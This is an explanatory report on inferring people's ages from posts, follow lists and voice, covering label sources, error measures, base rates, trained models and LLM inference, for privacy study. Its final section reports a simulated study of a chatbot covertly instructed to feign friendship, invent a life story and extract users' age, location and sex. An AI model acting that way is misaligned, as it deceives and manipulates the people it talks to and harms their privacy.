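# Inferring Age from Social-Media Posts and Voice: Methods, Accuracy, Privacy Risks and Defences

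## What is age inference, and how is its accuracy measured?

Age inference is the estimation of a person's age or age group from data in which they did not state it. The data can be posts, a list of followed accounts, a voice recording, or the words spoken in a recording. Age inference is a form of attribute inference, which means working out any personal trait, such as sex, income or home town, from other data. Researchers have trained computer models to infer age from writing since at least the mid-2000s, starting with blogs. People also do this without a model when they guess a stranger's age from a message.

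Here is an invented post:

> Twenty years since we left school and half the class turned up bald. Tried to explain a Discman to my daughter. She asked where the SIM card went.

Most of the evidence for the writer's age is in the post's content. People mostly leave school between 16 and 18, so the reunion puts the writer at roughly 36 to 38. Someone that age could have owned a Discman, a portable CD player, as a child in the 1990s. The daughter is old enough to ask about SIM cards, so the writer is unlikely to be under 25. Any of these clues could mislead (perhaps the writer went back to school at 30), but they agree with each other. The post's style adds a little evidence. *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues, 2014) brings together earlier studies which found that younger people use more drawn-out spellings, capitals, slang, internet acronyms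 and references to themselves. The post has almost none of these, which makes a teenage writer even less likely.

Style is the weaker guide to age and can be badly misleading. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six large language models (LLMs, models trained on vast amounts of text that answer written instructions) to match three handwritten exam answers to the students who wrote them, aged 17, 28 and 45. The exam question was "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The 17-year-old had written a formal, hedged paragraph, as teenagers do for a teacher, and one model, DeepSeek V4, attributed it to an adult in 38 of 42 trials. Lee used only three texts and chose them because they go against age stereotypes, so the results show how such errors happen but not how often.

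Stereotypes can mislead people who guess age from text. In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to guess users' ages from 20 tweets. The workers took golf as a sign of older age and anger as a sign of youth, though neither was significantly linked to age in that sample. Most of the cues they used were linked to age in the direction they assumed, but they gave those cues too much weight. There may also be a limit to how accurately any reader can infer chronological age from text. Sociolinguists distinguish it from social age, which depends on life events, and language follows social age at least in part. A 22-year-old with a mortgage and two children may write like a 32-year-old.

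### Stated, verified and inferred ages

Many people state their age online, and extracting a stated age is a different task from inferring one. *ReportAGE* (Klein, Magge and Gonzalez-Hernandez, 2021) describes a program that extracts stated ages from tweets. Search patterns find tweets that might mention an age, a neural network decides whether each tweet gives the writer's own current age, and 87 handwritten rules calculate the age, so that "tomorrow I'll be 20" yields 19.

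Even extracting stated ages produces errors. In the test, 80.5% of the ages that the program extracted were correct (its precision), and it found 91.4% of the ages it should have found (its recall). Most of its arithmetic errors were off by one year, because "my 22nd birthday" can mean a birthday today or the next one. In other cases it used somebody else's age. For example, it gave an age of 20 to a user who had two 21st birthday parties to attend. The program then ran on the full timelines of 245,927 users who had announced a pregnancy on Twitter, and found an age for 54% of them. The ages of the other 46% could only be inferred.

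This report uses "inference" in the loose sense common among privacy researchers, for any conclusion about a trait that the person did not disclose, whether it is drawn from posts or from voice. The international standard on age assurance, the umbrella term for any method a service uses to establish a user's age or age group, uses the word more narrowly. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) defines verification as a calculation from a verified year or date of birth, estimation as the analysis of biological or behavioural features that vary with age, and inference as a conclusion from verified facts that imply an age indirectly, such as having a credit card that a bank issues only to adults. By those definitions, a guess from posts or voice is an estimate. In an Australian government trial, the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E* counts contextual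 and behavioural signals as inference, while the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part D* counts voice modelling as estimation.

Inferring age is separate from identifying the person. A service can conclude that an anonymous account belongs to somebody in their thirties without knowing who they are, and ISO/IEC notes that age assurance does not always require a full identity. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between LLMs that deduce an attribute from innocuous data and LLMs that search the web and gather scattered facts about a known individual. A model that finds a woman's birthday on a fundraising page has looked up her age rather than inferred it. This matters for testing because a model that recognises an author, or can search for one, may score well on an age test without inferring anything.

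### Where the "true" ages come from

Every accuracy figure compares a guess with a label, the age that a dataset records as true. Few datasets take their labels from birth certificates, and the meaning of a score depends on how researchers got the labels.

The better labels come from asking people their age directly. The Fisher corpus, a collection of transcribed American telephone conversations, has a recorded age for almost every speaker. Flekova and colleagues asked 826 Twitter users for their year of birth in an online survey. Respondents can lie, but they have little reason to.

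People have more reason to lie about their age on a sign-up page, where they may be refused an account if they are too young. *Large-scale Gender/Age Prediction of Tumblr Users* (2020) reports that Tumblr asks new users for their age but does not check it, and that the company considers the answers unreliable. The paper instead uses about 3 million labels from inside Yahoo. Errors in sign-up ages may run mostly in one direction. If 12-year-olds claim to be 18, a model trained on those claims learns to treat 12-year-olds' writing as adult writing.

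Birthday posts can reveal users' ages without relying on what they entered at sign-up. For *Predicting age groups of Twitter users based on language and metadata features* (2017), Morgan-Lopez, Kim and colleagues searched Twitter for "Happy nth Birthday" with ages from 13 to 50, then removed joke ages and celebrities by hand. The final sample had 1,036 users aged 13 to 17, 1,634 aged 18 to 24 and 514 aged 25 or over. The method finds people whose birthdays are mentioned publicly, and they are mostly young. Because the birthday posts also state the user's age, the team deleted words such as "Birthday" and "16th" before training so that the model couldn't use them to identify the age group.

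Other teams have annotators search the web for clues to users' ages. For *Arap-Tweet* (2018), a collection of Arabic tweets, annotators tried to find each user's real name, then checked LinkedIn for an education history or Facebook for the year the user finished high school. If they found nothing, they replaced the user with another of the same region and gender. This fills the dataset but leaves out everyone who keeps their age off the web, and those are the people on whom an inference tool would actually be used. How well a model does on them remains unknown.

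Age labels can also come from human guesses. Klein and colleagues object to such labels because perceived age carries the annotators' systematic biases, and the evidence supports this. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues collected 41,989 guesses about 200 Dutch Twitter users from players of an online game. Players guessed too high for younger users and too low for older ones, with the gap starting in the late twenties and widening with age. A model trained on such guesses learns to predict perceived age. Flekova and colleagues compared guessed and self-reported labels for gender. A classifier trained on workers' guesses reached 83.4% accuracy, against 85.3% for one trained on self-reports. They had too few labelled users to repeat the test for age, where human guesses are much less reliable.

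The newest source of age labels is other models. In *SPARC*, Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) assembled transcripts from more than 12,500 podcast speakers, too many to contact, so they used ages that voice models had estimated from the audio. As a check, three people listened to 50 recordings. The models matched the majority of listeners 98% of the time on sex and 64% on age. The 64% measures agreement with perceived age, and nobody knows how often the labels match the speakers' real ages. When a text model fails to predict these labels, the error may come from the text model, the labels, or both.

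### Exact ages, age groups and baselines

For exact ages the usual score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average number of years by which the guesses miss, ignoring direction. With labels *y* and guesses *g* for *n* people,

MAE = (|g₁ − y₁| + |g₂ − y₂| + … + |gₙ − yₙ|) / n

If a method guesses 40 for five speakers aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, its errors are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 years, so its mean absolute error (MAE) is 12 years. The method gets this score without using the recordings, so 12 years is the baseline for these speakers. A real model must have a lower MAE to show that it has learned anything.

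Now let the five speakers be 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44. The same constant guess gets an MAE of 2.4 years. Nothing about the method has improved; the ages have just moved closer together. An MAE without its baseline is therefore close to meaningless, and "accurate to within three years" could describe an excellent model or a broken one. (Where a sample has a long tail of older people, the median age makes a slightly tougher constant guess than the mean, and careful authors use it.)

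Age estimates can be only slightly more accurate than a baseline that always guesses the sample's mean age. In the tweet experiment by Flekova and colleagues, a single worker who read the tweets was off by 7.31 years on average, about 15% less than the baseline's 8.61. Averaging nine workers' guesses reduced the error to 6.05 years. At least one published model has done worse than this baseline.

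Differences in the spread of ages also make it hard to compare accuracy between datasets. Nguyen, Smith and Rosé (2011), in *Author Age Prediction from Text using Linear Regression*, trained one model on blogs, Fisher telephone transcripts and posts from a breast cancer forum. By MAE, it did better on the blogs (4.2 years) than on the telephone calls (6.8). By correlation, which measures whether older people get higher guesses, it did better on the calls (0.74 against 0.70). They attribute this to the wider spread of ages among the callers, which allowed larger errors, and recommend reporting both measures. One of their results shows why. When they kept only the features common to all three datasets and did not readjust the model for the forum, its correlation there was 0.46, not far below the full model's 0.54, but its MAE was 17.5 years. The model could still rank people roughly by age,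 but its baseline age was wrong because the average forum member was far older than the average blogger.

Many studies sort people into age groups instead of predicting exact ages. The natural measure is then top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's first guess is the correct group. This score depends on how the groups are defined. Some earlier studies split people into two groups, at 30 or at 40. One widely used blog dataset has the groups 13–17, 23–27 and 33–42, which leaves out the hardest cases, such as 18-year-olds and 28-year-olds. The review *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (2017) found that accuracy falls as the number of groups rises. Most of the studies it covered stopped distinguishing ages somewhere between 30 and 40, so their models put 45-year-olds and 75-year-olds in the same group.

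Offering a list of options also makes a model look more accurate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 matched the 17-year-old's answer to the right label in 33 of 36 trials when Lee gave it three labels to choose from. When asked for an age without options, it came within three years 26% of the time.

Accuracy on age groups needs to be compared with a baseline, just as error on exact ages does. Morgan-Lopez and colleagues reported 73.7% accuracy across their three groups. Just over half of their test users were 18 to 24, so a program that always answered "18 to 24" would have scored about 51%. The model clearly learned something, but it beat that baseline by only about 23 percentage points.

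Speech researchers often test only whether two samples come from speakers in the same age group. The model scores each pair, and the tester counts any score above a chosen threshold as a match. Raising the threshold reduces the number of non-matching pairs accepted but increases the number of matching pairs rejected. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where these two mistakes are equally common, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The EER is a convenient summary, but Tsaprazlis and colleagues caution against relying on it alone. With the threshold set to accept only 1% of non-matching pairs, two LLMs with nearly the same EER differed more than twofold in the share of matching pairs they accepted.

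### Base rates

People who use the EER also see it as a strength that the measure does not change with the mix of cases in the test. But a platform that wants to find its under-18s has to consider the base rate, the share of its users who really are under 18.

A model with an equal error rate (EER) of 0.1, which would be a strong result, can be set to miss 10% of minors and wrongly flag 10% of adults. If 10% of 1,000,000 accounts belong to minors, the model flags 90,000 of the 100,000 minors and 90,000 of the 900,000 adults, so half of the people it flags are adults.

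With 5% minors, the same model flags 45,000 minors and 95,000 adults, and about 68% of those flagged are adults. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *r* the share of minors flagged and *f* the share of adults wrongly flagged, the proportion of flagged accounts that really belong to minors is

r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

| Minors among 1,000,000 accounts | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Adults among those flagged |
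|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180,000 | 80,000 | 31% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 95,000 | 68% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 92% |

The model classifies 90% of accounts correctly in every row. At a base rate of 5%, a program that labels everyone an adult is 95% accurate but finds no minors, so accuracy is a poor guide when one group is small.

In the birthday-post study, the model put 219 test users in the 13–17 group, and 64 of them (29%) were adults. Minors made up about a third of the test set. If they made up 10% of a platform's users and the model's error rates stayed the same, roughly 64% of the accounts it flagged as minors would belong to adults. The true figure might be somewhat lower, because most adults in the test were 18 to 24 and so the easiest to mistake for minors.

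Improving the model's recall barely helps here because adults so outnumber minors. The adult share of its flags depends mainly on how rarely it flags an adult by mistake. To keep that share to one in ten on the platform with 5% minors, while still catching 90% of the minors, the model could wrongly flag only about one adult in 190.

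## How do trained models estimate age from posts, profiles and follows?

To build a trained model, researchers collect accounts with age labels, turn each account's posts or follows into numbers, fit a formula that links the numbers to the ages, and test the formula on new people. Large language models (LLMs) can now guess age from text without these steps. But the trained models of the 2010s still show most clearly what reveals age, and they need little enough computing power to run on hundreds of millions of accounts.

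### A weight for every word

The simplest design is a list of words, called a lexicon, with a number attached to each. Sap, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Developing Age and Gender Predictive Lexica over Social Media*, built one from Facebook status updates that users of the MyPersonality app had agreed to share along with their ages. They kept English speakers under 65 who had written at least 1,000 words, then trained the model on 72,874 of them and held back 1,000 others for the main test.

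For each user they put all the posts in one pile, ignored word order, and worked out what share of the pile each word made up. They dropped words that fewer than 1% of users had used. The estimate is then a weighted sum of those shares plus a constant:

estimated age = w₀ + Σ w(word) × (number of times the person used the word ÷ total words the person wrote)

Here w(word) is the word's weight, w₀ is the constant, and Σ means adding up over all the words in the lexicon. The table applies the formula to two invented writers, each with 2,000 words of posts, using four made-up weights and a constant of 25. The weights are large because the shares are tiny.

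| Word | Toy weight | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| haha | −300 | 20 uses: −3.0 years | 2 uses: −0.3 years |
| school | −400 | 10 uses: −2.0 years | 6 uses: −1.2 years |
| daughter | +500 | 0 uses: 0 | 12 uses: +3.0 years |
| mortgage | +2,000 | 0 uses: 0 | 4 uses: +4.0 years |
| Estimated age (25 plus the above) | | 20.0 | 30.5 |

Writer B mentions school because her daughter goes to one, but word counts don't record whose school it is, so the formula lowers her estimated age by 1.2 years. A full lexicon has far more words, so other evidence usually outweighs an error like this.

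The real weights come from ridge regression. The computer looks for the weights that make the following total as small as possible across the training users:

Σ (actual age − estimated age)² + α × Σ w²

The first part penalises wrong estimates and the second penalises large weights, with α setting the strength of the second penalty. Without the second part, a rare word that a few 50-year-olds happened to use could get an enormous weight. The computer also fits all the weights together. People who write about their hair tend to mention brushing and cutting it too, so fitting each word separately would count the same evidence three times.

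On the 1,000 unseen Facebook users, the lexicon's mean absolute error (MAE) was 3.40 years, against 6.14 for always guessing the average age of 23. Sap and colleagues then tested it on 1,520 Facebook users spread almost evenly from 13 to 60. The error doubled to 6.94 years, and the baseline's rose to 11.62. The lexicon's error was 40 to 45% lower than the baseline's in both tests, but the 3.40-year figure applies only to the first, very young group.

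Accuracy depends heavily on the amount of text. The correlation between estimated and actual age was 0.83 with all of a user's messages (205 on average), 0.82 with 100 messages, 0.69 with 20, 0.45 with five, and 0.16 with one, which is close to useless. The toy weights show why short samples give poor estimates. In a ten-word post that contains "school" once, the word's share is one tenth, so the formula subtracts 40 years from 25 and gives an age of minus 15.

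The model must be tested on people whose posts were not used in training, not just on new posts from the same people. If half of one man's posts go into training and half into the test, the model can learn that whoever writes about a certain football club and a certain breed of dog is 34. It will then estimate his age correctly from his other posts without having learned anything about 34-year-olds in general.

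### Dutch tweets and birthday tweets

Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues (2013), in *How Old Do You Think I Am?*, had annotators work out the ages and life stages of Dutch Twitter users, then trained models to predict age group, life stage and exact age. To predict age group (under 20, 20 to 39, or 40 and over), they used logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of word counts, as the lexicon does, and converts it into a probability for each group.

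*On the use of distributed semantics of tweet metadata for user age prediction* (Pandya, Oussalah and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier work in which a model put 86% of 2,494 users in the right age group. Always answering "under 20", the youngest group, would have been right for about 63% of them. The model correctly identified 98% of the youngest group, 75% of the middle group and 45% of the oldest.

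For exact ages, the model was off by less than four years on average, which the University of Twente's *Computer guesses age and gender of tweeters* called slightly better than a human. That advantage depended on the amount of text. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues later ran an online guessing game with only 20 to 40 tweets from each of 200 accounts. Individual players were off by 5.75 years on average and the model by 6.15. Averaging all the players' guesses for each account reduced the error to 4.84 years.

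*TweetGenie* (Nguyen, Trieschnigg and Meder, 2014) describes a public website where the team also made the model available. Visitors entered a Dutch Twitter account and got an age estimate based on its latest 200 tweets. The site produced 87,818 predictions in its first week, and thousands of visitors submitted the correct age. This was a rare test of an age model on people who chose to use it. The researchers checked a sample of 150 corrections, judged 135 to be valid, and measured an error of 6.1 years on those. The error on a separate sample of 50 accounts was 6.18 years. Both errors were about 50% higher than the one in the press release, which the researchers attributed to visitors being older than the Dutch Twitter users in the original data.

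The birthday-tweet study by Morgan-Lopez and colleagues compared tweet text with profile metadata as ways to estimate age. They built 38,152 language features from each user's latest 200 tweets, including words, two- and three-word phrases, stretched spellings, emoji and swear words. They added 48 metadata features, such as follower count, tweeting frequency and how long the account had existed. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each age group and assigned each person to the group with the highest probability.

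Their scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R).

| Information used | All groups | 13–17 | 18–24 | 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing from group sizes) | 38% | – | – | – |
| Metadata only | 57% | 55% | 68% | 25% |
| Words that mark age on Facebook | 67% | 67% | 71% | 55% |
| Tweets only | 72% | 70% | 76% | 65% |
| Tweets and metadata | 74% | 73% | 76% | 67% |

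Adding metadata to the tweets improved results by only two points. Metadata alone performed poorly, identifying just 17% of the people aged 25 or over. Still, a recently opened account was the strongest single sign that a user was under 18. The word "school" was a sign of the youngest group, and "college", "semester" and "drunkard" were signs of the middle one.

The numbers "18" and "21" were also among the best predictors of being 18 to 24. They may come from birthday messages that the team's clean-up missed, in which case part of the model's score came from stated ages.

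Other profile details, such as first names, give some indication of age. *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (Chamberlain, Humby and Deisenroth, 2017) describes an earlier method that looked up a user's first name in US social security records, where some names cluster sharply in a few birth years. The method fails for anyone who uses a nickname or was born outside the US.

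PAN, a series of contests in analysing the authorship of texts, gave competing teams the same task and age groups. In 2014, teams had to sort authors into five groups (18–24, 25–34, 35–49, 50–64 and 65 or over). This is harder than the task in most studies because it splits the over-35s into three groups. Pandya and colleagues note that models built on short word sequences were relatively ineffective there, while one team did well with features that measured how similar a text was to each group's writing. In 2016 the contest moved to cross-genre prediction, in which models are tested on a kind of text they were not trained on.

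### Why older writers are harder to place

These models use both topics and writing style as clues. TIME's *Niiiiiiiiice* (2013) reported that among Dutch Twitter users, the strongest signs of youth included "school", "I", "haha" and the plain smiley face. Older users wrote longer tweets with longer words and more prepositions, wished people "good morning" or "take care", and posted more links and hashtags. In the American birthday tweets, people aged 25 or over also used more links and fewer smiley emoji.

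Nguyen told TIME that the language of a 13-year-old and an 18-year-old differs far more, on average, than that of a 40-year-old and a 50-year-old. One reason may be the topics people write about. Between 13 and 25, most people finish school and many start college or a first job, and at each step they constantly use words that they later drop. Later events are much less tied to age. People may have a first child at 24, at 41 or never, so a model can infer little more from "daughter" than that the writer is probably not a teenager.

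Change in writing style also levels off with age. Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues link this to sociolinguistic findings that people aged about 30 to 55 use the most standard language because they face the most pressure at work to conform. Younger and retired people use more non-standard forms. If that holds online, retired people should be easier to identify than 50-year-olds, but the Dutch data included too few retired people to check.

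Another cause lies in the training data, which has few older people in it. When someone's posts give little evidence either way, the fitted formula returns something near the average age of the training users, which was 23 for the Facebook lexicon. A 55-year-old who writes in plain standard English will therefore come out far too young. Adding older people to the training set would reduce this error, but it cannot create differences in language that aren't there. The players of the Dutch guessing game had no training set and still guessed too low for older users, which suggests that the shortage of data is only part of the problem. (The players may have assumed that Twitter users are young, so this is not conclusive.)

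Morgan-Lopez and colleagues suspected both causes in their own results. Their oldest group was the smallest and covered ages 25 to 50, so it combined students finishing a degree with parents of grown children. They suggest splitting it into spans of five or ten years, which would make the people in each group more alike but leave fewer of them to learn from.

People of any age can differ greatly from the pattern. The Dutch system estimated that one 24-year-old was 17 because the user wrote constantly about themselves and put punctuation in odd places.

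### Inferring age from follows alone

The methods described so far need text, but most accounts have hardly any. Chamberlain and colleagues found that the median account among 700 million on Twitter had posted four tweets. Their method uses only the list of accounts that a person follows.

The researchers first searched the 700 million profile descriptions, in four languages, for statements such as "I am a 22 year old". This gave 133,000 active accounts with a stated age, or 0.02% of the total. The search made some mistakes, such as recording an Irish opera production as an 11-year-old because its profile included the date "Jan 11". They removed 246 accounts that distorted the model.

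Few older people state their age, so the researchers also searched for people who called themselves retired (176,748 accounts) or grandparents (63,895). They put the retired people in the 65-or-over group and counted each grandparent as one-third of a person in each of the three oldest groups.

The method then applies Bayes' rule, which combines how common each age group is with how well the group fits the evidence:

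P(group | follows) ∝ P(group) × P(follows account 1 | group) × P(follows account 2 | group) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the computer rescales the results to add up to 100%. The first term comes from the census and a survey of American internet users, which together put 14% of Twitter users at 18 to 24 and 23% at 35 to 44. The other terms come from the labelled accounts. The model uses 103,722 followed accounts, each with more than ten labelled followers.

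The researchers illustrate this with an invented 22-year-old user. He follows 73 accounts, eight of which are in the model, including Lord_Voldemort7. The model estimates that 0.25% of people aged 18 to 24 follow that account, compared with 0.03% of people aged 35 to 44. Comparing only these two groups, the calculation is 14 × 0.25 against 23 × 0.03, so the younger group is about five times as likely. He also follows OlanRogers, an account about 12 times as popular with the younger group, which raises the odds to nearly 60 to 1. Using all eight accounts and all ten age groups, the model gives about a 70% chance that he is 18 to 24, 18% that he is 16 or 17, and 8% that he is 25 to 34.

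None of the labelled 35- to 44-year-olds followed the Twitter account Lord_Voldemort7. If the model had set that group's probability of following it to zero, a single follow would have ruled out the whole group. The model avoids this by starting from an account's overall popularity on Twitter and adjusting that estimate using the account's labelled followers. The more labelled followers an account has, the more they influence the estimate.

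The multiplication treats each follow as separate evidence, which makes the model overconfident. Four of the made-up user's eight accounts belong to Universal's theme parks and their Halloween events. Someone who follows one of them is likely to follow the others whatever their age, yet the formula counts all four in full, so the 70% is probably too high.

The test used 41,462 labelled accounts that the model had not seen. The model chose the correct one of ten age groups 31% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing from the survey. But almost half of the test accounts were in the 65-or-over group, because so many labels came from the word "retired", so always answering "65 or over" would have scored 49%. That is a harsh test of the model, which assumed that only 4% of Twitter users were that old. A better measure is accuracy within each age group, averaged across the ten groups. By that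 measure the model scored 28%, compared with 10% for blind guessing. A list of follows therefore carries information about age, but not enough to place most people in a narrow group.

Accuracy was much higher, at 86%, when the model sorted accounts into three broad groups (under 18, 18 to 44, and 45 or over). Always answering "45 or over" would have been right 74% of the time. The model found 68% of the under-18s, and 76% of the accounts it placed in that group belonged there.

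The 86% score reported by Chamberlain and colleagues is hard to compare with the Dutch model's, although they point out that the two are equal. Each score mostly reflects performance on one age group, because most of the Dutch users were in the youngest group and most of Chamberlain's were in the oldest. Chamberlain's method did much better on older people, finding 95% of those aged 45 or over, while the Dutch model found 45% of its oldest group. Interests may well keep changing with age after language use has stabilised. However, many of the older people in Chamberlain's data had announced their retirement, and people who put "retired" in a Twitter profile may follow golf and politics more than other 68-year-olds do.

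The method can estimate the ages of people who have never posted, which language models cannot do, because it uses follow lists, which were public by default on Twitter. Its accuracy for them is uncertain, because every account in the test had described its owner in the profile, and every account labelled by a stated age had tweeted or followed somebody in the previous three months. An earlier study of 58,466 Facebook users in the United States similarly predicted their ages from the pages they had "liked", with a correlation of 0.75.

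### From word counts to embeddings

Models that count words treat "mum" and "mother" as unrelated. Later models replaced counts with embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Pandya and colleagues used embeddings of tweets, of the titles of linked pages and of words that often appear alongside a hashtag, whereas earlier models had counted links and hashtags but ignored their content. Their neural network beat the older kinds of model by up to 12.3% on Dutch tweets and by up to 9.8% and 6.6% on two English datasets.

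Embeddings do not always predict age much better than word counts. *A Comparative Analysis of Classic and Deep Learning Models* (Liu, Singh and Mneimneh, 2021) compared the two on Twitter users whose ages came from Wikidata, a public database of mostly notable people. It sorted the users into two age groups, split at 45, and then into three, split at 35 and 55. Embeddings clearly improved gender prediction but improved age prediction only marginally, and the paper concluded that simple models were good enough.

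One of their examples may help explain this, as their tuned network rated "No, I don't know" and "I do not know" as almost identical, with a similarity of 0.955 out of 1, because they mean the same thing. But the choice between "don't" and "do not" may help indicate a writer's age.

Embeddings also make models easy to build. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), Agarwalla and Sayer ran more than a million Reddit comments through a small, freely available embedding model and trained two basic classifiers on the resulting embeddings. They report that the score for telling under-25s from everyone else was 0.24 higher than always guessing the larger group would give.

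That figure makes the model look better than it is. The score averages the two groups' F1 scores, so if the groups are equal in size, always naming one of them scores 0.33. The model would then score about 0.58, and tossing a coin would score 0.50. Agarwalla and Sayer had also picked out the most promising forums before the final run, and they do not mention keeping each author's comments entirely in either training or test data. The remaining signal is weak, but each prediction used only one comment, a setting where the Facebook lexicon got almost nothing.

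### What happens as language and platforms change

The posts behind most of these scores date from 2004 to 2015. Someone who was 17 when Morgan-Lopez's team began collecting birthday tweets in 2014 is now about 29. If they still write "lol", a model from 2014 will count it as a sign of youth. Morgan-Lopez and colleagues warned at the time that adults were already using "LOL" more than children were, and that children were moving on to emoji. They expected such models to need continual updating.

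A model that relies on words about school and work should stay accurate longer than one that relies on slang or emoji. Each generation uses words like "homework" and "semester" at about the same age, but people keep their generation's slang and emoji as they get older.

Metadata may be the least reliable kind of clue across different years and platforms. In 2014, when Twitter was eight years old, an account's age was the best single clue that a user was under 18, but the cut-off between a "new" and an "old" account moves every year. The clue also disappears when people of all ages join a new platform at the same time.

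The closest evidence on how time affects accuracy comes from moving a model between platforms. The Facebook lexicon, trained on posts from 2009 to 2011, had an MAE of 5.76 years on blogs from 2004, barely better than the baseline's 6.11. A lexicon that Sap and colleagues trained on blogs had an MAE of 3.63 on the same bloggers. The Facebook lexicon's correlation was still 0.71, so it ranked the bloggers by age fairly well and mostly got the scale wrong. Both the platform and the years differed, so we can't tell how much of the loss was due to time.

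The loss can also be repaired by training on data from the new platform. A lexicon trained on Facebook posts and blogs together was off by 3.42 years on Facebook and 3.76 on blogs, nearly as good as the specialised versions. Morgan-Lopez's team refitted the weights of a list of age-related words from Facebook research on tweets and got an F1 score of 67%, five points below that of a model built from the tweets themselves. So the words that mark age carry over fairly well between platforms, but their weights need to be refitted on new labelled data.

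Researchers could test directly whether a model becomes less accurate over time by training it on posts from one year and scoring it on posts that different people of known age wrote several years later. Neither Sap's team nor Morgan-Lopez's ran this test, so the accuracy they measured is a poor guide to how accurate their models would be on posts written in 2026.

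## How well do large language models guess age from text?

Large language models (LLMs) can guess a writer's age without a set of accounts labelled by age, because they were trained on much of the public internet, where people mention school years, first jobs and old television programmes alongside dates and ages. Anyone can paste posts into a chat window and ask how old the writer is.

LLMs can also use facts that word counts miss. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, work through a comment whose writer grumbles about traffic and prices in what is evidently Qatar, then recalls coming home from school and watching the opening ceremony of the 2010 Asian Games. A word-count model would take "school" as a sign of youth and make nothing of the rest. An LLM can combine the two facts. A schoolchild with a clear memory of the ceremony was probably 10 to 15 in 2010,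 so the writer would be 26 to 31 in 2026. (Makhlouf and colleagues give 28 to 33, which does not follow from their own assumption.)

Estimating age from a memory in a comment also requires the comment's date. Someone who was in first grade during the 1969 moon landing was born around 1963, so they were about 50 if they wrote the comment in 2013 and about 60 if they wrote it in 2023.

### GPT-4 and 520 Reddit profiles

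Most later work on this ability builds on *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), which gave nine LLMs the Reddit comments of 520 people and tested whether they could infer eight traits: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The comments dated from 2012 to early 2016, and the longest profiles ran to about four and a half pages. The prompt described the model as an expert investigator playing a guessing game, put a date before each comment, and called for step-by-step reasoning followed by three guesses in order of likelihood.

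GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did best. Its top-1 accuracy across all the traits was 85.5%, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its top-1 accuracy was 78.3% for age, compared with 97.8% for sex, 92.7% for place of birth and 62.5% for income. Larger models did better than smaller ones. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% overall, and the largest scored 66%. Makhlouf and colleagues later found that larger models also tended to do better within the same family, but not between families, as a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

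Two of the researchers spent 112 hours labelling the profiles. GPT-4 processed them in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or less than four cents a person.

GPT-4 probably inferred age from the text of these comments, not from memorised training data about who wrote them. To test for memorisation, Staab and colleagues gave the models the openings of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The models reproduced only material that appears all over the web, such as well-known jokes and web addresses. The team could not run this check on Anthropic's Claude models.

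### What the 78% measures

Staab and colleagues had no record of anyone's true age. Two researchers read the comments, estimated each person's age or age range, and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. A model's guess counted as right if it fell within five years of their estimate. The 78.3% is therefore how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers who had the same comments, the subreddit names and a search engine.

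If the readers and the model made the same mistake, the model's guess counted as correct. Shared mistakes are quite likely. Players of the Dutch guessing game consistently underestimated older writers' ages, and a model that learned from human writing may have picked up the same assumptions. When the researchers labelled about a quarter of the data twice, the two readers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both felt fairly sure of. Their judgements were therefore consistent, but they could still have made the same mistakes, such as taking a 55-year-old for 40.

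The people in the test were also unusually easy to profile. Staab and colleagues drew them from 381 subreddits where comments tend to reveal personal details, including forums for teenagers, students and retired people, and asked the labellers to build a set of profiles that contained such details. Even so, the labellers could suggest an age for only 149 of the 520 people, and the researchers dropped the 29 age labels they were least sure of, leaving 120. GPT-4's accuracy on age is unknown for the other 77% of profiles.

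The readers also rated how hard each of the 120 age labels was to work out. They gave 44 the easiest rating, which they reserved for traits that the text states outright ("I am 19 years old"). Another 43 needed a simple step, 29 needed some reasoning, and four needed an online search. Reading off a stated age is extraction rather than inference, so the 44 inflate GPT-4's score of 94 out of 120. If GPT-4 got all 44 stated ages right, it got 50 of the other 76 right, or 66%. If it missed 15% of the stated ages, as it did with the easiest labels across several traits combined, it got about 75% of the others right.

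The paper gives no baseline score for always guessing the same age. If most of the 120 people were in their twenties, a constant guess of 25 would have been within five years of many of their ages.

### A chatbot with a hidden task

Staab and colleagues also tested an LLM that could ask questions. Somebody could run a chatbot that seems to be making friendly conversation while following secret instructions to find out users' location, age and sex. The researchers thought it unethical to try this on real people, so they used GPT-4 to simulate both the users and the chatbot. The 20 invented users each had a set age, job and home, and instructions to write in character without revealing these details. The chatbot had instructions to invent a life story, tell anecdotes that would invite anecdotes in return, and guess the user's details once it had enough information.

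In 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess at the user's age was right 49.6% of the time. It did better on location (60.3%) and sex (67.9%), though guessing sex at random would be right about half the time.

One of the published conversations suggests why age was harder. The chatbot pretends to be Canadian and asks a 31-year-old software engineer in Zurich how he copes with coding in winter, noting privately that a long-standing routine might hint at his age. He talks about shovelling snow, his poor skiing and fondue at the Christmas market. Within a few turns the chatbot has narrowed his home to the mountains of Europe, but it still describes his age as uncertain in its notes. Small talk is full of weather and food, which point to a place, but people don't always mention the dated memories or life events needed to infer age.

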